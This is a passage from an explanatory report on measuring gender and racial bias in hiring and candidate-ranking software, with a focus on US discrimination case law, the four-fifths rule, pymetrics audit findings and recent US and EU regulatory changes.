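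The benchmark is also weak because it includes every searchable CV, whatever the person's occupation. Having more vacancies for electricians than for nurses on Jobindex would put the ratio below 1 even if recruiters treated everyone alike. Kaya and Bogers also compared the people contacted with the CVs in each of 87 job categories, and women were over-represented in only 13. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians, 0.87 for nurses and midwives, and 1.39 for executives and board members. The mix of vacancies is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the categories are broad and may hide differences in qualifications.

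Kaya and Bogers also checked whether balanced shortlists got fewer positive replies. The balanced shortlists got very slightly more, with a correlation of 0.067, so there is little sign that contacting more women means getting fewer positive replies at Jobindex.

### Which design to use

An outsider with an ordinary recruiter's account can compare matched profiles, but the other designs usually need the company's help. Changing the gender signal is the best first test for a company that wants to know whether its ranker responds to gender, because the company can test as many profiles as it likes without waiting for outcomes.

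| Design | Question it can answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matched profiles | Do women rank below men whose visible profiles are similar? | Ranked lists, gender labels and full profiles |
| Outcome test | Would swapping neighbouring women and men improve the outcome that the ranker predicts? | Ranks, gender labels and outcomes for thousands of lists, plus an estimate of position bias |
| Changed gender signal | Does the name or stated gender alter a candidate's score or rank? | The scoring model, or a site that accepts test profiles |
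| Comparison with recruiters | Are the ranker's shortlists more or less balanced than those of people filling similar vacancies? | Records of recruiters' choices, the platform's candidate database and gender labels |

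## How discrimination law uses labour-market comparisons

US courts have compared employers' staff with labour statistics for about half a century. The main federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US lawyers call direct discrimination "disparate treatment" and indirect discrimination "disparate impact", and statistics can be evidence of either. The leading cases concern race, but the statistical reasoning also applies to gender.

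### From truck drivers to teachers

In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. Of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers, 8 were Black. In Atlanta, where Black people made up 22 per cent of the metropolitan population, all 57 of the company's long-distance drivers were white. If 57 drivers were drawn at random from that population, the chance that none would be Black is less than one in a million.

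The judges rejected the company's argument that statistics alone could never prove discrimination. They said that statistics were valid proof, and that the government also had testimony about more than 40 incidents. Fair hiring normally produces, over time, a workforce whose makeup is roughly like that of the local population, so a large and lasting imbalance is often a sign of deliberate discrimination. But Title VII does not require a balanced workforce, small samples are weaker evidence, and an employer can try to show that the pool of qualified applicants differs from the general population.

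The general population was a reasonable benchmark for truck drivers because many people can drive a truck or learn to. Teachers need qualifications, so when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) a few weeks later, it set a narrower benchmark, the qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. Hazelwood, a suburban district near St Louis, had hired 405 teachers in the two school years after Title VII began to cover public employers, and 15 of them were Black.

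The two sides disagreed about the labour market. The government counted teachers in both St Louis County and the city of St Louis. The district wanted to leave out the city, whose schools were trying to keep their teaching staff 50 per cent Black. The judges measured the gap in standard deviations:

z = (expected hires − actual hires) / √[ n × p* × (1 − p*) ]

Here n is the number of people hired and p* is the benchmark. The courts treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to doubt that hiring was unrelated to race.

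| Labour market | Black teachers (%) | Expected hires | Actual hires | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County and city | 15.4 | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| County alone | 5.7 | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

The judges sent the case back to the trial court to decide which labour market was relevant, and suggested that the best figure might lie between the two. The gap reaches two standard deviations with a benchmark of 6.1 per cent, not far above the district's figure, and three with a benchmark of 7.7 per cent.

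Justice Brennan, who joined the majority, noted that a gap of 1.7 standard deviations would not rebut the government's case, even though it would not strengthen it. Justice Stevens, who dissented, reported a law clerk's calculation that random hiring would produce a shortfall that large only about 5 per cent of the time. He also thought the city clearly belonged in the labour market, because a third of the newly hired teachers lived there.

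### The same test on a ranked list

For a ranked list, the calculation is the deviation at k divided by the standard deviation used earlier for a labour benchmark:

z = D(k) / √[ p* × (1 − p*) / k ]

Suppose an employer in the suburbs searches for civil engineers, and 16 of the first 100 candidates are women. Women make up 26 per cent of civil engineers in the city and 19 per cent in the suburbs (both figures are invented). The table also shows a shorter list and a longer one with the same share of women.

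| First k candidates | Women | Standard deviations below the city's 26% | Standard deviations below the suburbs' 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 16 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 7.2 | 2.4 |

At rank 100, the same list deviates by 10 points when the city is used as the labour market and by 3 points when the suburbs are used. Only the first deviation is suspicious by the Supreme Court's rule of thumb.

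Under Justice Stevens's approach, an auditor would check where the candidates live. If 60 of the 100 live in the city and 40 in the suburbs, the weighted benchmark is 23.2 per cent and the gap is 1.7 standard deviations. An auditor who chose the city as the benchmark after seeing the list could present the same data as a violation.

The number of standard deviations depends on the number of candidates as well as the labour-market benchmark. In a list of 1,000, a deviation of 3 percentage points can exceed two standard deviations, yet an outdated benchmark could easily be wrong by that much. An auditor should therefore report the deviation in percentage points alongside the number of standard deviations.

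### Comparing like with like

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wards Cove Packing Co., Inc. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned salmon canneries in Alaska. Most workers on the canning lines were Filipino or Alaska Native, while most of the better-paid workers, such as engineers, bookkeepers and boat crews, were white. The canning workers cited this difference as evidence of disparate impact.

The judges rejected the comparison by five to four, because a company does not recruit its accountants or doctors from the canning line. They said the right comparison was with qualified people in the labour market or, where those figures are hard to get, with qualified applicants. At one cannery, 17 per cent of new hires for medical jobs were non-white, compared with 52 per cent of canning workers. If fewer than 17 per cent of qualified applicants were non-white, hiring could hardly have caused the gap.

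The majority also required workers to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity, because it feared that employers would otherwise adopt quotas to protect themselves from lawsuits. The dissenters objected that separate proof for each practice was impossible in this case. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress kept the requirement but added an exception for decision processes whose parts can't be analysed separately. It also made employers prove that a practice with a disparate impact is job-related and necessary for the business, a burden that the majority had placed on workers.

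A deviation from national labour statistics, like the overall imbalance at the canneries in *Wards Cove*, doesn't identify a practice responsible for it. Comparing the top k with the retrieved pool comes closer to doing so because it isolates the ordering. But the majority in that case added that the analysis would change if the employer's own practices had deterred qualified people from applying. The same reasoning would apply to a search filter that excludes qualified women.

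According to the same opinion, a balanced final result is not a defence if one step in the process has a disparate impact. A list that matches its benchmark at rank 100 would therefore not protect an employer whose filters had unfairly screened out women.

### The four-fifths rule

When an employer has applicants, US agencies usually compare selection rates instead, under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. A group's selection rate is the percentage of its applicants who are selected, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, suggests adverse impact.

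In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) also require the difference to be statistically significant:

z = (h − s) / √[ r × (1 − r) × (1/n + 1/m) ]

Here s and n are the group's selection rate and number of applicants, h and m are the same figures for the group with the highest selection rate, and r is the selection rate for both groups together. A difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. Suppose an employer selects 21 of 100 women and 60 of 200 men. The impact ratio is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70, but z is 1.7, so the difference is not significant. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z is 5.2.

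A recruiter's search has no applicants, and a ranked list has no cut-off that separates selected people from rejected ones. An auditor can treat the retrieved pool as applicants and the top k as selected, but then the result depends on k. Here is an invented pool of 200 people, 60 of them women:

| First k candidates | Women | Women's rate (%) | Men's rate (%) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
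| 25 | 5 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 12 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 27 | 45.0 | 52.1 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 60 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.00 |

The list fails the four-fifths rule at rank 25 and passes at rank 100. Every list passes at its last rank, whatever its order. The failure at rank 25 is fragile because two more women on the first page would raise the ratio to 0.91, and z is only 1.2.

Another mistake would be to apply the 0.8 threshold to women's share of the top k divided by the benchmark. That is a ratio of shares, not of selection rates. If s is now women's share of the top k and p is their share of the pool, women's impact ratio relative to men is

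[s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − p) / p]

If women are 20 per cent of the pool and 16 per cent of the top k, the ratio of shares is 0.80 and the impact ratio is 0.76. If they are 80 per cent of the pool and 64 per cent of the top k, the ratio of shares is still 0.80, but the impact ratio is 0.44.

### What applicant records can reveal

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants by how they play online games. The records, which outside auditors usually lack, cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the software recommended 58 per cent of a position's applicants, and the researchers assume that employers rejected nearly everyone else.

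With all positions pooled, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants. The impact ratios for Black and Asian applicants are 0.90 and 0.91, so the software passes the four-fifths rule for both groups. The company's researchers had reached the same conclusion.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. Recommending Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most-selected group would have added about 41,000 recommendations.

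*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. These patterns cancel out in the total. Sorting the positions studied into broad occupational groups still hid most of the problem. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

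The findings concern race, and about 60 per cent of applicants had not reported theirs. The researchers could not measure how well applicants would have done the job, so they do not claim that any employer broke the law. But applicant records avoid several doubts about labour statistics, because everyone counted had applied for that position and received a recorded result.

An average deviation curve can hide gaps in opposite directions, just as the pooled figures did, so an auditor should test each occupation before averaging. A single first page usually has too few candidates for such a test, whereas the pymetrics positions averaged 2,404 applications each. With a benchmark of 20 per cent, two standard deviations are 16 percentage points on one first page, but only 3.6 across 20 independent first pages for the same job title.

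Testing many occupations also produces false alarms. Among 40 job titles with no real disparity, about two would fail a test at the 5 per cent level. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among flagged positions. It reduced the share of positions flagged for adverse impact from 17.6 to 10.6 per cent for Black applicants, and from 6.1 to 0.8 per cent for Hispanic applicants.

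### US rules in late 2026

Until recently, many companies working for the U.S. federal government had to compare their staff with labour statistics. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) describes the old rules, which required non-construction contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000 to estimate the availability of women and minorities for each group of jobs. These estimates drew on the outside labour market and the contractor's existing staff. A contractor that employed fewer women than expected had to set a goal at least equal to women's estimated availability.

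Construction contractors instead had a fixed goal that women work 6.9 per cent of the hours in each trade. The government set that figure in 1978 and never changed it.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on 21 January 2025, and the department's rescission of the regulations took effect on 26 October 2026. Contractors no longer have to produce availability analyses or set these goals, though Title VII still forbids them to discriminate.

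On 23 April 2025, Trump signed another order, whose stated aim is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in the law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281*). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), all agencies must give low priority to enforcing this liability, and the administration will review pending cases. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objects that the order also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift settlements already won.

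The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers themselves. The main change is that the government is less willing to bring or support such cases.

The Uniform Guidelines are also losing official support. The law firm NT Lakis reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, and that the federal personnel office then dropped them from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, plans to rescind much of its version too. According to an article in the National Law Review, the final rule was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but the commission had not issued it when the article appeared.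 The law firm DLA Piper still advises employers to monitor adverse impact.

Private lawsuits may therefore matter more. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker sued Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

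The judge rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because screening applicants is not the same as finding them. A search tool for recruiters helps employers find people, so that theory might be stronger against a company like LinkedIn.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the percentages of women and men who score above the median. This solves the cut-off problem by always using the middle of the list. The invented list of 200 would have a ratio of 0.86 at that cut-off, compared with 0.58 on its first page.

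The city's rules cover people who have applied for a specific job, and its guidance exempts searches of a résumé database. An ordinary search on LinkedIn therefore seems to fall outside the audit requirement. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even where the law applies, the guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers, which could hide adverse impact in individual positions. They also cite research showing that employers often decide for themselves that the law does not apply to them.

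### Is re-ranking by gender legal?

Measuring a deviation does not change anyone's rank, but re-ranking to match a gender target can put a man below a woman with a lower score because of his gender. Title VII protects men as well as women. It forbids employers to classify applicants by sex in ways that deprive them of opportunities, and since 1991 it has also forbidden altering the results of employment-related tests based on sex when selecting or referring candidates. Whether a search score counts as such a test is unsettled.

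The main argument for re-ranking comes from Supreme Court decisions that allowed voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Kaiser had reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers. According to FindLaw's case summary, this was to last until their share of the plant's skilled jobs approximated their share of the local labour force, which was about 39 per cent. The Court upheld the plan, and in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) it upheld one that considered gender in promotions.

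In June 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action plans. The vote does not reverse the two decisions, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes. But the law firm AGG warns, in *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*, that employers can no longer rely on the guidelines for legal protection.

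Defenders of re-ranking can add that a search result is not a hiring decision. Everyone stays in the list, the recruiter can keep reading, and the method helps men when they are scarce near the top. Staying in the list matters less if recruiters stop after the first page, and helping men in one search doesn't compensate a man who was moved down in another.

LinkedIn's published method also differs from the plans in *Weber* and *Johnson*. Those were employers' efforts to correct an imbalance in their workforce, whereas LinkedIn's re-ranking had no end date and followed the gender mix of each retrieved pool, whether or not an employer had an imbalance to correct. The legal risk is therefore real and probably higher than when LinkedIn introduced the method in 2018. Removing a scoring feature that is irrelevant to the job, or widening a search that excludes qualified women, is easier to defend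 because neither requires software to use gender to rank individuals.

### Indirect discrimination in EU law

The EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment in employment forbids neutral-looking practices that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless they pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. It sets no four-fifths threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women could satisfy. The court thought this gap too small on its face to show indirect discrimination, but said that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. Since the comparison is between people whom the rule affects, the retrieved pool would usually be a better benchmark for a ranker than national labour statistics. If a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove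 that there was none, so an outside audit could help a claimant even without access to the software. Re-ranking carries legal risk in the EU too, because in *Kalanke* (1995) the same court ruled against automatic preference for equally qualified women. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the start of the resulting duties, but the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest.
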